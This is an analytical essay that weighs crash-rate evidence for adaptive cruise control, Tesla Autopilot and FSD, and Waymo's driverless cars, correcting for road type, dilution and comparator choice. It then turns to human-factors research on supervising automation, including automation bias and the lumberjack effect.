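ACC and partial automation were optional extras on the cars in these studies, and HLDI warns that people who pay for them may differ from people who do not. Its model adjusts for the driver's age, sex and marital status, the state, the number of vehicles per square mile and several other factors. Insurance files don't record how patient drivers are or whether they use a phone at the wheel, so the model can't adjust for those differences.

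Even the adjustment for age can be incomplete. Cicchino put drivers aged 25 to 64 in one group, although a 26-year-old and a 60-year-old probably differ in their crash risk and their willingness to pay for extras. If the buyers in that group are older on average than the non-buyers, the systems will appear to improve safety more than they do.

The bias can also run the other way if people buy ACC because they have long commutes in heavy traffic, where there are more chances to hit the car ahead. The slow-road check suggests that the Rogue's buyers were safer than average, but this may not be true of other models' buyers.

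### Why rare use hides an effect

Comparing cars with and without a system works well for AEB because drivers leave it on. Mueller reports that researchers checked more than 2,000 vehicles that had come to dealerships in 2023 and found AEB switched on in 93% of them. Drivers have to turn on ACC and partial automation for each use, and many seldom do.

The Volvo drivers used the system for between 0.2% and 65% of their highway miles. In a study of General Motors' Super Cruise that Cicchino describes, drivers never used the system in 28% of the cars that had it. In the other cars, they used it for an average of 40% of the miles on roads where it was available, but in nearly half of those cars they used it for less than 10%. Drivers also use these systems less on bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road, so the share of dangerous situations in which the system is on may be even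 lower than the share of miles.

Written as a formula, the dilution described earlier is

rate ratio = 1 − share of crash risk while the system is on × reduction while it is on.

The effect on a car's overall crash rate depends on what share of its crashes would have happened in the miles driven with the system on. This can differ from the share of miles, since some miles are riskier than others. If the share of crashes is 15% and the system prevents a fifth of them, the rate ratio is 1 − 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.97. Even if chance were the only source of uncertainty, each group would need about 8,300 crashes for a 95% confidence interval around that ratio to just exclude 1.00. The Rogues with partial automation had 73 rear-end crashes on highways.

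The same formula shows why a null result is weak evidence. For the Rogue's highway crashes, the interval for adding ACC to AEB ran from 31% fewer crashes to 18% more. If drivers had ACC on for 15% of the risk, an ACC that prevented every rear-end crash while in use would give a ratio of 0.85, and one that doubled the crash rate while in use would give 1.15. Both ratios fall within the interval, so the data are almost no help in judging whether a driver is safer with ACC on or off.

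Crash and insurance records are better evidence of whether buying the system makes a car safer overall, because they also reflect how owners use it. For the Rogue, as noted earlier, nearly all of the apparent benefit of ACC came from the AEB sold with it. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats". The data are consistent with that comparison, but also with a system that prevents a moderate share of crashes while it is on. Cicchino also cites a study by Leslie and others that found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. In the Exponent review by Lennox and colleagues, however, every statistically significant crash result pointed to lower risk.

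### The most that partial automation could prevent

In 2021, Americans drove 26% of their miles on interstates, but only 10% of crashes happened there. Many of those crashes were of kinds that partial automation is not meant to prevent. Cicchino reports that rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstates made up about 6% of all police-reported crashes.

If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate driving, it could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes. Automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention already stop some of these. If they stop a third, and partial automation prevents a fifth of the rest, total crashes would fall by 0.4%, far too little to show up in national statistics.

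Mueller cites an estimate that if automated cars drove every interstate mile without crashing, deaths would fall by 17% and injuries by 9%. The possible reduction is larger for deaths because crashes at interstate speeds are more severe. A supervised system would achieve much less, since the estimate assumes perfect automation that drivers never switch off.

These figures are national averages, and someone who commutes on an interstate has more to gain than someone who drives mainly in town. They also leave out other fast roads where people use ACC. A system can prevent no more crashes than would have happened without it, but there is no such limit on the additional crashes drivers could have if they stop paying attention.

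### Newer and larger comparisons

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US government, has a much larger data set. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers and 7.7 million cases in which one of these vehicles was in a crash reported to the police in 16 states. It estimates that automatic emergency braking (AEB) cut rear-end crashes by 49.1%, with a narrow interval of 48.5 to 49.7%.

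The study has no mileage data. Instead, it uses crashes in which another car ran into the back of the car under study, on the assumption that AEB does not affect how often this happens. For rear-end crashes,

rate ratio = (equipped cars striking / equipped cars struck) / (unequipped cars striking / unequipped cars struck).

If equipped cars strike another car 50 times for every 100 times they are struck, and unequipped cars strike another car 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, the ratio between the two groups is 0.5. Cars that spend more time in heavy traffic have more crashes of both kinds, so differences in where people drive largely cancel out. This avoids the mileage problem in the Rogue study.

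The formula would be less suitable for ACC. If ACC sometimes brakes for no reason and gets the car hit from behind, the additional crashes would make the formula overestimate how much the car was in traffic. If needless braking caused 5% more such crashes, ACC would appear to prevent about 5% of the crashes in which the car hits another, even if it prevented none.

PARTS did not estimate an effect for ACC, but it examined lane centring, the steering half of partial automation. Cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance (also called lane departure prevention) had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, and cars that also had lane centring had 4.4% fewer. For crashes with at least moderate injuries, the reductions were 9.2% and 10.6%. Lane centring therefore made no clear difference in either case. The study covers all roads and has no data on whether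 any system was on, so rare use could hide a benefit here as well.

Insurance data on newer cars show larger reductions, but they don't isolate ACC either. HLDI (2025) studied Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 with increasingly full bundles of equipment. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that property damage claims were 13% lower with AEB alone and 39% lower with the fullest bundle. Claims for injuries to others were 9% and 21% lower, respectively, though the 21% reduction was not statistically significant.

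The fullest bundle includes ACC, but also pedestrian detection, lane departure prevention, a driver attention alert and automatic braking in reverse. Reverse braking could account for a good part of the reduction, because reversing into things is a common cause of minor claims. Comparing neighbouring bundles cannot isolate the effect of ACC either, because Mazda first added it together with lane departure warning and high-beam assist.

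More years of data will reduce chance variation, but cars without these systems are becoming less common. Collision Repair Mag reports that 68% of 2023 models have ACC and 54% have lane centring. Cars without AEB are already scarce among newer models. Newer cars tend to crash less for other reasons, so when almost all of them have AEB, its effect is hard to separate from the effect of being new. PARTS had to apply a correction to cars from 2020 onwards to avoid overstating AEB's effect. As ACC spreads in the same way, the cars without it will increasingly be the cheapest versions, whose owners and other equipment are likely to differ even more from those of the cars that have it.

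## Crash rates with the system on, off, and with no driver

In-use studies compare crashes per mile with the system on and with it off. This avoids the dilution in the insurance studies, which counted all the miles driven by cars that had a system, including those with it off. But usually only the carmaker knows when a system was on, so most of the figures come from companies that sell the systems. Drivers also choose when to use the systems, and mostly do so on safer roads.

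### How road type biases the comparison

Suppose cars crash 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and 0.5 times elsewhere, whether or not the system is on.

| Invented example | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23 |
| System off | 30% | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41 |

Driving looks 1.8 times as safe with the system on, although the system has no effect at all.

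The best remedy is to compare the two modes on the same kind of road. If a company publishes only one overall rate for each mode, an analyst can still estimate the motorway rate from the share of miles on motorways, m, and the danger of other roads relative to motorways, r:

motorway rate = overall rate / (m + (1 − m) × r).

In the example r is 2.5, and the formula gives 0.2 for both modes, as it should.

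### Tesla's Autopilot figures

From 2018, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for cars using Autopilot and for cars driven manually with active safety features such as AEB. It counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. From mid-2018 to early 2021, there were about 28 such crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 49 in manual driving, so the Autopilot rate was 43% lower.

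Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, corrected these rates for road type. Tesla had not published its mileage by road type, so he took the breakdown from a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, driven largely around Boston. In that study, 93% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles were on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, which he treated as freeways. He took the difference in crash risk between road types from a US project that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars, who had 2.01 times as many severe or police-reportable crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

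With these numbers, the formula gives about 26 crashes per 100 million freeway miles with Autopilot and 28.5 without it. Autopilot's advantage shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two of the eleven quarters it had the higher adjusted rate.

The result depends heavily on r. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| Danger of other roads relative to freeways | Autopilot's crash rate compared with manual driving |
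|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% lower |
| 2.0 (Goodall's value) | 10% lower |
| 2.3 | The same |
| 3.5 | 34% higher |

The value of 0.9 comes from airbag crashes in the project Goodall used, which are closest to Tesla's definition but number only about ten. The value of 3.5 comes from airbag crashes in manually driven Teslas in North America in 2025, as reported in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety data for European regulators. By then, 46% of manual miles were on highways. Using that share instead of 30% would make Autopilot's rate 14% higher rather than 34% higher. Data from 2025 may not fit cars from 2018, so this does not show that Autopilot was dangerous, but the 10% advantage could easily be zero or negative.

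Goodall also corrected for age, because Tesla owners are older than average. About 48% of them were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of licensed drivers. If Tesla drivers had the same age mix as all US drivers, their crash rates would be about 11% higher. This correction affects comparisons between Teslas and other cars, but not between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall had to assume the same ages for both. Koopman and Widen may have misread this figure when they attributed an 11% increase to switching such a feature on.

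Besides road type, the modes differ in the manoeuvres they include. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which is riskier than staying in a lane. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, but those five seconds cover only part of such a manoeuvre.

### A larger advantage from revised data

Lennox and colleagues applied Goodall's method to a longer run of Tesla's reports and found a larger advantage for Autopilot. According to their regression, Autopilot's crash rate was about 20% lower than the manual freeway rate at the start and 50% lower three years later. The difference was statistically significant.

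However, Tesla had revised its past figures in January 2023. Goodall (2024) compared the original and revised figures in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*. For the eleven quarters he had studied before, the revision raised the average manual rate from 49 to 71 crashes per 100 million miles but changed Autopilot's rate little. The new manual rate was supposed to combine driving with and without active safety features. In eight of the eleven quarters, it was higher than the original rates for both kinds of driving, which is impossible for an average unless the underlying counts also changed.

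Tesla said it had removed duplicate reports, crashes without an airbag or restraint deployment, and invalid mileage records. Removing mileage could raise a crash rate, but removing crashes should not. The revised rate was close to the old rate for driving without active safety features, even though AEB turns on automatically at the start of every drive. Goodall considered unusual definitions and missing data as explanations but could not determine the cause.

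Lennox and colleagues consulted Tesla's figures in May 2023, after the revision. Their manual freeway rate starts at about 40 crashes per 100 million miles. Tesla's revised figures would give about 42 for that starting rate, while the original figures would give 28.5, barely above Autopilot's rate. Much of Autopilot's larger advantage therefore seems to come from a change in the manual rate that nobody outside Tesla can explain. The fall in Autopilot's rate does not depend on that change. It could reflect better software, newer cars or a shift in where people used the system.

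### What counts as convincing evidence

Lennox and colleagues also describe a study of General Motors' Super Cruise by Leslie and others (2022), which compared how often the system was on in crashes with how often drivers used it on roads where it works. There were only eight relevant crashes, and the result was not statistically significant.

Eight crashes are too few to show whether Super Cruise changes the risk. If drivers have it on for 40% of those miles and it has no effect, about three of the eight crashes should happen with it on. If it halves the risk, about two should. Even if only one of the eight happened with it on, that would be weak evidence of a benefit, because one or none would occur by chance 11% of the time if the system had no effect.

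Lennox and colleagues conclude that every statistically significant result in the crash studies favours partial automation, while IIHS sees no convincing evidence that it prevents crashes. They disagree less about the numbers than about what a significant result proves. For example, Lennox and colleagues count insurance results for BMW as favourable, although the BMWs with partial automation also had better automatic emergency braking.

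In her slow-road check on the Nissan Rogue, Cicchino found a 43% gap. Under Lennox and colleagues' rule, it would count in favour of the system, but she took it as a sign of other differences between the cars or their owners. Her reading is more plausible, because a statistically significant gap is unlikely to be due to chance but could be due to such differences. Still, Lennox and colleagues are right that these studies give no sign of an overall increase in crashes.

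### Full Self-Driving in North America

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also turns at junctions, obeys traffic lights and changes lanes by itself on ordinary streets. It is still partial automation, so the driver must supervise it.

The evidence for FSD is better than it was for Autopilot, because Tesla has published crash counts and miles for each kind of road. The table covers North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one in which an airbag or other one-use restraint deploys. The manually driven cars had AEB and other active safety features.

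| Major collisions per million miles (number of collisions) | FSD | Manual driving | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 (142) | 0.213 (2,430) | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
| Main through roads | 0.144 (29) | 0.459 (1,153) | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Busy town streets | 0.383 (162) | 0.760 (6,275) | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local streets | 0.597 (49) | 0.999 (2,810) | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |

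Across all roads, the crash rate was 61% lower with FSD than with manual driving. Road type explains part of the difference, because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. If FSD had covered the same mix of roads as manual driving, its rate would still have been about 48% lower.

The dashboard also allows a rough version of the calculation that Najm and colleagues made for an earlier field test, with AEB activations in place of conflicts. On highways, AEB activated 26% as often per mile with FSD as in manual driving. But there were 3.8 major collisions for every 1,000 activations with FSD and 1.8 in manual driving, or 2.1 times as many. Multiplying the two ratios gives

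0.26 × 2.1 = 0.55,

the highway ratio in the table. The other three kinds of road show the same pattern.

A supervised system that prevents most emergencies but does worse in those that remain would produce this result. The result does not prove that drivers using FSD react badly, because FSD may resolve the easy cases before AEB has to act, leaving the hard ones. Some major collisions also have nothing to do with AEB, such as when another car runs into the Tesla.

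Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and calls the results "observational associations". When drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, some of the riskiest miles count as manual driving.

The cars and drivers differ as well. The FSD figures cover only cars with a recent version of Tesla's computer, whereas the manual figures cover nearly all Teslas with active safety features. On highways, older Teslas without those features had major collisions at three times the rate of manually driven Teslas with them. Automatic emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are only a fraction of all crashes, so it cannot explain a threefold difference. The age of the car, its owner or where it is driven must matter a good deal.

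Location alone can produce a difference as large as the one Tesla reports for FSD. In Europe, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million highway miles. That was 45% below the rate for the same kind of driving in North America, and almost exactly the North American rate with FSD. In the Waymo study *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) found that crashes with reported injuries were nearly 3.5 times as frequent per freeway mile in Atlanta as in Phoenix. If people use FSD more in safer places, the highway figures will overstate its benefit.

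A reduction of about half is too large to dismiss, and it appears on every kind of road. A fairer test would compare the same drivers and cars on the same roads in similar weather and traffic. Tesla could come closer to this by publishing results for cars that use FSD on only some trips, with the trips matched by place and time.

### What Tesla counts as a crash

Tesla counts minor collisions as well as major ones. In a minor collision, no restraint deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 s. The rate of minor collisions was 48 to 59% lower with FSD than in manual driving with active safety features, depending on the road.

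These definitions leave out some serious crashes. Suppose a car weighing 2,000 kg hits a pedestrian weighing 80 kg at 50 km/h. If the pedestrian is thrown forward at the car's speed, the impact slows the car by only

50 × 80 / 2,080 = 1.9 km/h.

Hitting a pedestrian counts as neither a major nor a minor collision unless an airbag or similar device deploys, although it could kill the pedestrian. This omission matters because pedestrians are among those most likely to be hurt if a driver's attention lapses. It affects manual driving too, but it may not exclude the same share of crashes in both modes.

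The five-second rule also applies to FSD, so Tesla can't class a crash as manual just because the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. But a driver who takes control six seconds before a crash, about 180 m away at 30 m/s, counts as driving manually, even if FSD created the danger. Such crashes are probably uncommon, because most emergencies develop faster. If the driver takes over and avoids a crash, no crash is counted against FSD. That is appropriate for judging the supervised system, but the figures don't show how safely FSD would drive alone.

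### Comparisons with the average driver

Tesla's advertised advantage depends greatly on the comparator. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* gives these figures from Tesla's website:

| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD | 5.1 million |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 2.3 million |
| Average US driver, as estimated by Tesla | 699,000 |

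Drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) went 2.2 times as far between major collisions as people driving similarly equipped Teslas manually, and 7.3 times as far as Tesla's estimate for the average driver.

Tesla made that estimate by dividing the miles driven by all US vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. If two cars collide and one is towed, both count, even if no airbag deployed in either. Tesla counts its own cars in such crashes only if their own restraints deployed. The average vehicle on North American roads is also more than 12 years old. Tesla split the national average into highway and other driving using the pattern in its own manually driven cars, because the government data had no comparable split.

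Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called Tesla's November 2025 report "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis". Reuters found a similar mismatch in Tesla executives' claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, the claim compared FSD crashes in which airbags deployed with all US crashes, including minor ones. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data. They also urged the agency to require better crash reporting.

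Tesla's crash rate for manual driving varies between its publications. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports that in the third quarter of 2025 Tesla recorded one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it. Tesla's dashboard for regulators shows one major collision per 2.1 million miles in the same quarter for manual drivers with active safety features. The two publications must define crashes, miles or manual driving differently. Using the dashboard's figure for manual driving would reduce Autopilot's apparent advantage from 6.4 times to about 3 times, before any correction for road type.

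In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas over possible failures by FSD to obey traffic signals and stop signs. In the crash-rate formula, such failures count among the hazards that the system creates. A low overall crash rate would not show that FSD handles red lights well, because the driver or another road user may prevent a crash when FSD runs one.

Comparing crash figures that count different things can also make Tesla look worse. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's estimate that human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles. But operators of automated taxis must report crashes with any property damage, including scrapes far too gentle to meet Tesla's definition of a minor collision. The robotaxis may still have been less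 safe than human drivers, but the fourfold difference does not measure how much less safe.

### FSD in Europe

FSD reached European customers in April 2026, after the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it. By June, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had also accepted it. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the collisions up to 24 August.

| European customers | FSD | Manual driving with active safety features |
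|---|---|---|
| Highways | 3 collisions in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km |
| Other roads | 9 collisions in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km |
| Total | 12 collisions in 102.1 million km | 627 in 1,295.7 million km |

Tesla reports that FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions per kilometre than manual driving with active safety features. But FSD drivers again spent more of their time on highways. They had 12 collisions, and at the manual rates for each kind of road they would have had about 40, so the ratio corrected for road type is 3.4. With so few collisions, chance alone gives that ratio a range of about 1.9 to 6.5. In July, Tesla's uncorrected ratio had been 5.2, over 65 million km.

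These drivers were also new to FSD, and in the Volvo trials drivers became more distracted as they got used to the system. The European data covers less than five months, all in spring and summer, so the data cannot show whether FSD's drivers will become less attentive or how they cope with winter roads.

Regulators have disagreed about whether FSD is ready. RDW helped check the North American data, including whether Tesla had assigned crashes to the right mode. It also reviewed 1,000 test runs and said that Dutch customers had driven 24 million km "without relevant incidents". Checking the data makes counting errors less likely, but it does not correct for differences in when and where people use FSD. France rejected the system in its existing form in July 2026, citing speeding among its reasons, and Sweden and Finland raised concerns.

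Carscoops reports that a Tesla manager told Swedish regulators FSD could save 32,000 lives. The estimate used US data and assumed that Teslas with FSD replaced all vehicles. For comparison, 19,400 people died on the EU's roads in 2025. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures".

### Cars with no driver

If automation can drive safely alone, a supervised system has to be compared with both driverless automation and an unaided driver. The best evidence on driverless safety comes from Waymo, whose Level 4 taxis drive with no one at the wheel in parts of several US cities.

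Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for IIHS. Waymo has to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They compared the rate per mile of the crashes that met this standard with the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same areas and years.

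Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. The last result is reassuring, because a car that often braked needlessly should be hit from behind more often.

The comparison may understate Waymo's advantage because the human figures include only reported crashes, and NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to the police. But the human drivers included people in old cars without AEB, so the 68% figure doesn't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver in a new car.

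*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates, because few companies publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, whereas the two were equally common for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path also made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. Jang used a language model to classify the crash descriptions, but the rear-end result is based on the points of contact that companies recorded.

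Injury counts are harder to interpret because 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty car, with nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes caused injuries.

### What a supervisor adds

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Uber drivers, self-driving test cars with a safety driver on board, and driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise. All the driving was in San Francisco, and none of it was on freeways.

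| San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Test cars with safety drivers | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

Test cars with safety drivers had about the same reported crash rate as Uber drivers, but the companies testing them had to report every crash with damage or injury, while Uber drivers may not have reported all their minor ones. Two studies that put recording equipment in ride-hail cars in San Francisco estimated 36 and 50 crashes per million miles, compared with 15.5 in Uber's reports. The test cars' rate was 57 to 69% below those two estimates. Scanlon and colleagues argue that neither Uber's reports nor the recorded data contain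 enough detail about severity to match them to crashes of automated cars.

The table also doesn't establish that safety drivers made no difference for Waymo and a large one for Cruise. Its row for test cars combines Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox, whose software varied in quality. Most of the supervised driving was done earlier than the driverless driving, which was more often at night, when there was less traffic. Waymo had only 14 driverless crashes, so its true driverless crash rate could have been anywhere from about 8 to 24 per million miles, a range too wide to show a difference.

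A more basic problem is that companies remove safety drivers when they think the software is ready. Suppose a company's early software would crash 60 times per million miles by itself, and safety drivers prevent 45 of those crashes, leaving 15. The company then improves the software until it would crash only 10 times per million miles by itself, and removes the safety drivers. The crash rate falls from 15 to 10, so supervision seems to have made the cars more dangerous, although it had prevented most crashes. Keeping the safety drivers might have brought the rate below 10, or they might have added crashes by intervening when they should not have.

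Waymo's 68% advantage is over human drivers, not over the same cars under supervision, so it does not answer this question either. It also does not show what would happen if Tesla removed the driver from FSD, because FSD uses different software and sensors and operates almost everywhere.

To measure how a safety driver affects the crash rate, a company would have to run the same software on the same roads at the same time and randomly choose which cars had a safety driver. The nearest substitute is the simulation behind Waymo's estimate that safety drivers prevented about 60% of contacts.

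Even a randomised trial with professional safety drivers would provide little evidence about ordinary owners, who may have bought the system so they could relax.

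## How far the results carry to supervised automation outside driving

The crash-rate formula applies to any job in which a person supervises an automatic system and deals with what the system cannot handle. Jobs differ in how much the system can handle and how often the supervisor misses something it can't. Five features of ACC affect how often the driver misses something, and other kinds of automation may lack some of them.

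| Feature of ACC | Risk when the feature is missing |
|---|---|
| The driver keeps part of the task | Rises, because nothing makes the supervisor look |
| The driver has only seconds to act | Falls, if the supervisor uses the extra time to check |
| The driver can see the hazard directly | Rises, because the supervisor depends on what the system shows |
| The driver gets frequent feedback | Rises, because false beliefs about the system last longer |
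| The system does one narrow job | Could rise or fall: its limits are harder to learn, but it may handle more |

Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) write in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* that systems such as ACC keep drivers in the loop by requiring them to monitor the road and control part of the driving. For this to work outside driving, the person's part of the task has to depend on the same information as the machine's part. Steering makes a driver look at the road, where a stopped car would also appear. When the car steers as well, drivers look away more.

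A direct view helps only if people use it. In a simulated air traffic control task, participants could see every aircraft. Software highlighted those that might be on conflicting courses, and other automation did more of the work. Participants were worse at noticing that the other automation had failed when the highlighting had failed too. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) attributes this to their relying too much on the highlighting to direct their attention.

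Drivers get plenty of feedback on how ACC handles ordinary following, because they feel within seconds whether the car has slowed, but almost none on how it handles rare hazards such as stopped vehicles.

### Watching gauges with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automatic aid with people who had none. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer for a little over an hour. They used a joystick to track a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

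The full scores are in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA.

| Average result | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Events noticed, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | – | 3.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for people without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated this result as a warning about modern cockpits, and the published abstract states that people without automation outperformed those with it. Over all 100 events, however, people with the aid made fewer errors (about 11, compared with about 16 for people without it), because they avoided more errors on the 88 ordinary events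 than they added on the 12 abnormal ones.

The aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per ordinary event and reduced them by about 0.52 per event on which it failed. If people had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the break-even point would have been a failure rate of about 20%. They might have watched a worse aid more closely, so the true limit could be higher.

The scoring makes the contrast on the unannounced events look somewhat sharper than it was. People without the aid got 18% of the ordinary events wrong, where only the right response counted. They missed only 3% on the six unannounced events, partly because any response to those counted as noticing.

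The task resembled ACC in some ways, since the job was narrow, the gauges were easy to see, and people had 10 seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal. But using the joystick kept their eyes on the target instead of the gauges. Because a gauge returned to normal even if nobody responded, people could also miss an event without finding out.

On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain the misses. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges missed more events. They resemble the drivers who waited for ACC to brake.

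A second experiment by Skitka tested remedies with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. Students taught about these two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events. Warning people about these errors can make them check a machine's instructions, but it doesn't alert them to events the machine fails to announce.

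Professional pilots made similar errors in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they later wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The test had no unaided group, so it cannot show how many would have shut down the engine without the message.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

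Human factors researchers call one version of this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. As a system takes over more of a job, performance improves while the system works and gets worse when it fails. Linda Onnasch and others tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, often including no automation at all.

They ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsens with every step. The correlation averaged +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed (nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased. In eight of the nine experiments that measured both kinds of performance, more automation had a better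 effect on routine work than on work after a failure.

The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, with a correlation of −0.90 for performance after a failure. But only two of the six experiments in that group appear to have measured this. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. It is plausible that the trade-off steepens when automation starts choosing actions, but the evidence is thin.

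Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. A correlation of −0.34 could come from operators who were half a second slower or from operators who were helpless, and the break-even condition depends on which. It also depends on how often the automation fails, and in an experiment the experimenter sets that rate. The meta-analysis therefore supports the claim that people tend to cope worse with failures of more capable automation, but it cannot show whether they would be safer with less of it.

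Most of the participants in earlier studies were students, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system manually and with software at three degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling faults, and it improved situation awareness on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

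Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had simulated the wrong failure, because a valve stuck while the software that supported the operators kept working. They also objected that the study had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. In the awareness test, operators said which readings were important, not what the readings were. The operators had reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

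The experiment is still relevant, even though the objection about the valve is a good one. Drivers using ACC also have to deal with faults and hazards while the system is working normally, and a small loss of attention could do the most damage then. If a crew handles a stuck valve just as well with automation as without it, that is mild evidence against such a loss, at least among experts whose job is to watch the plant.

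Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds in real work. Jamieson and Skraaning went further in an exchange before their simulator study. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in complex systems. If they are right, a driving simulator is also a poor guide to a power station, whatever features the two jobs share.

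### When the human has the last word

ACC slows the car without waiting for the driver's approval. Many other systems only give advice, and a person can reject good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

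The differences here are in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, so the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Both results can be true because the AI was often better than the person. People working with AI did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, but 0.46 better than either alone when the person was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three accuracy figures from each of two tasks.

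| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

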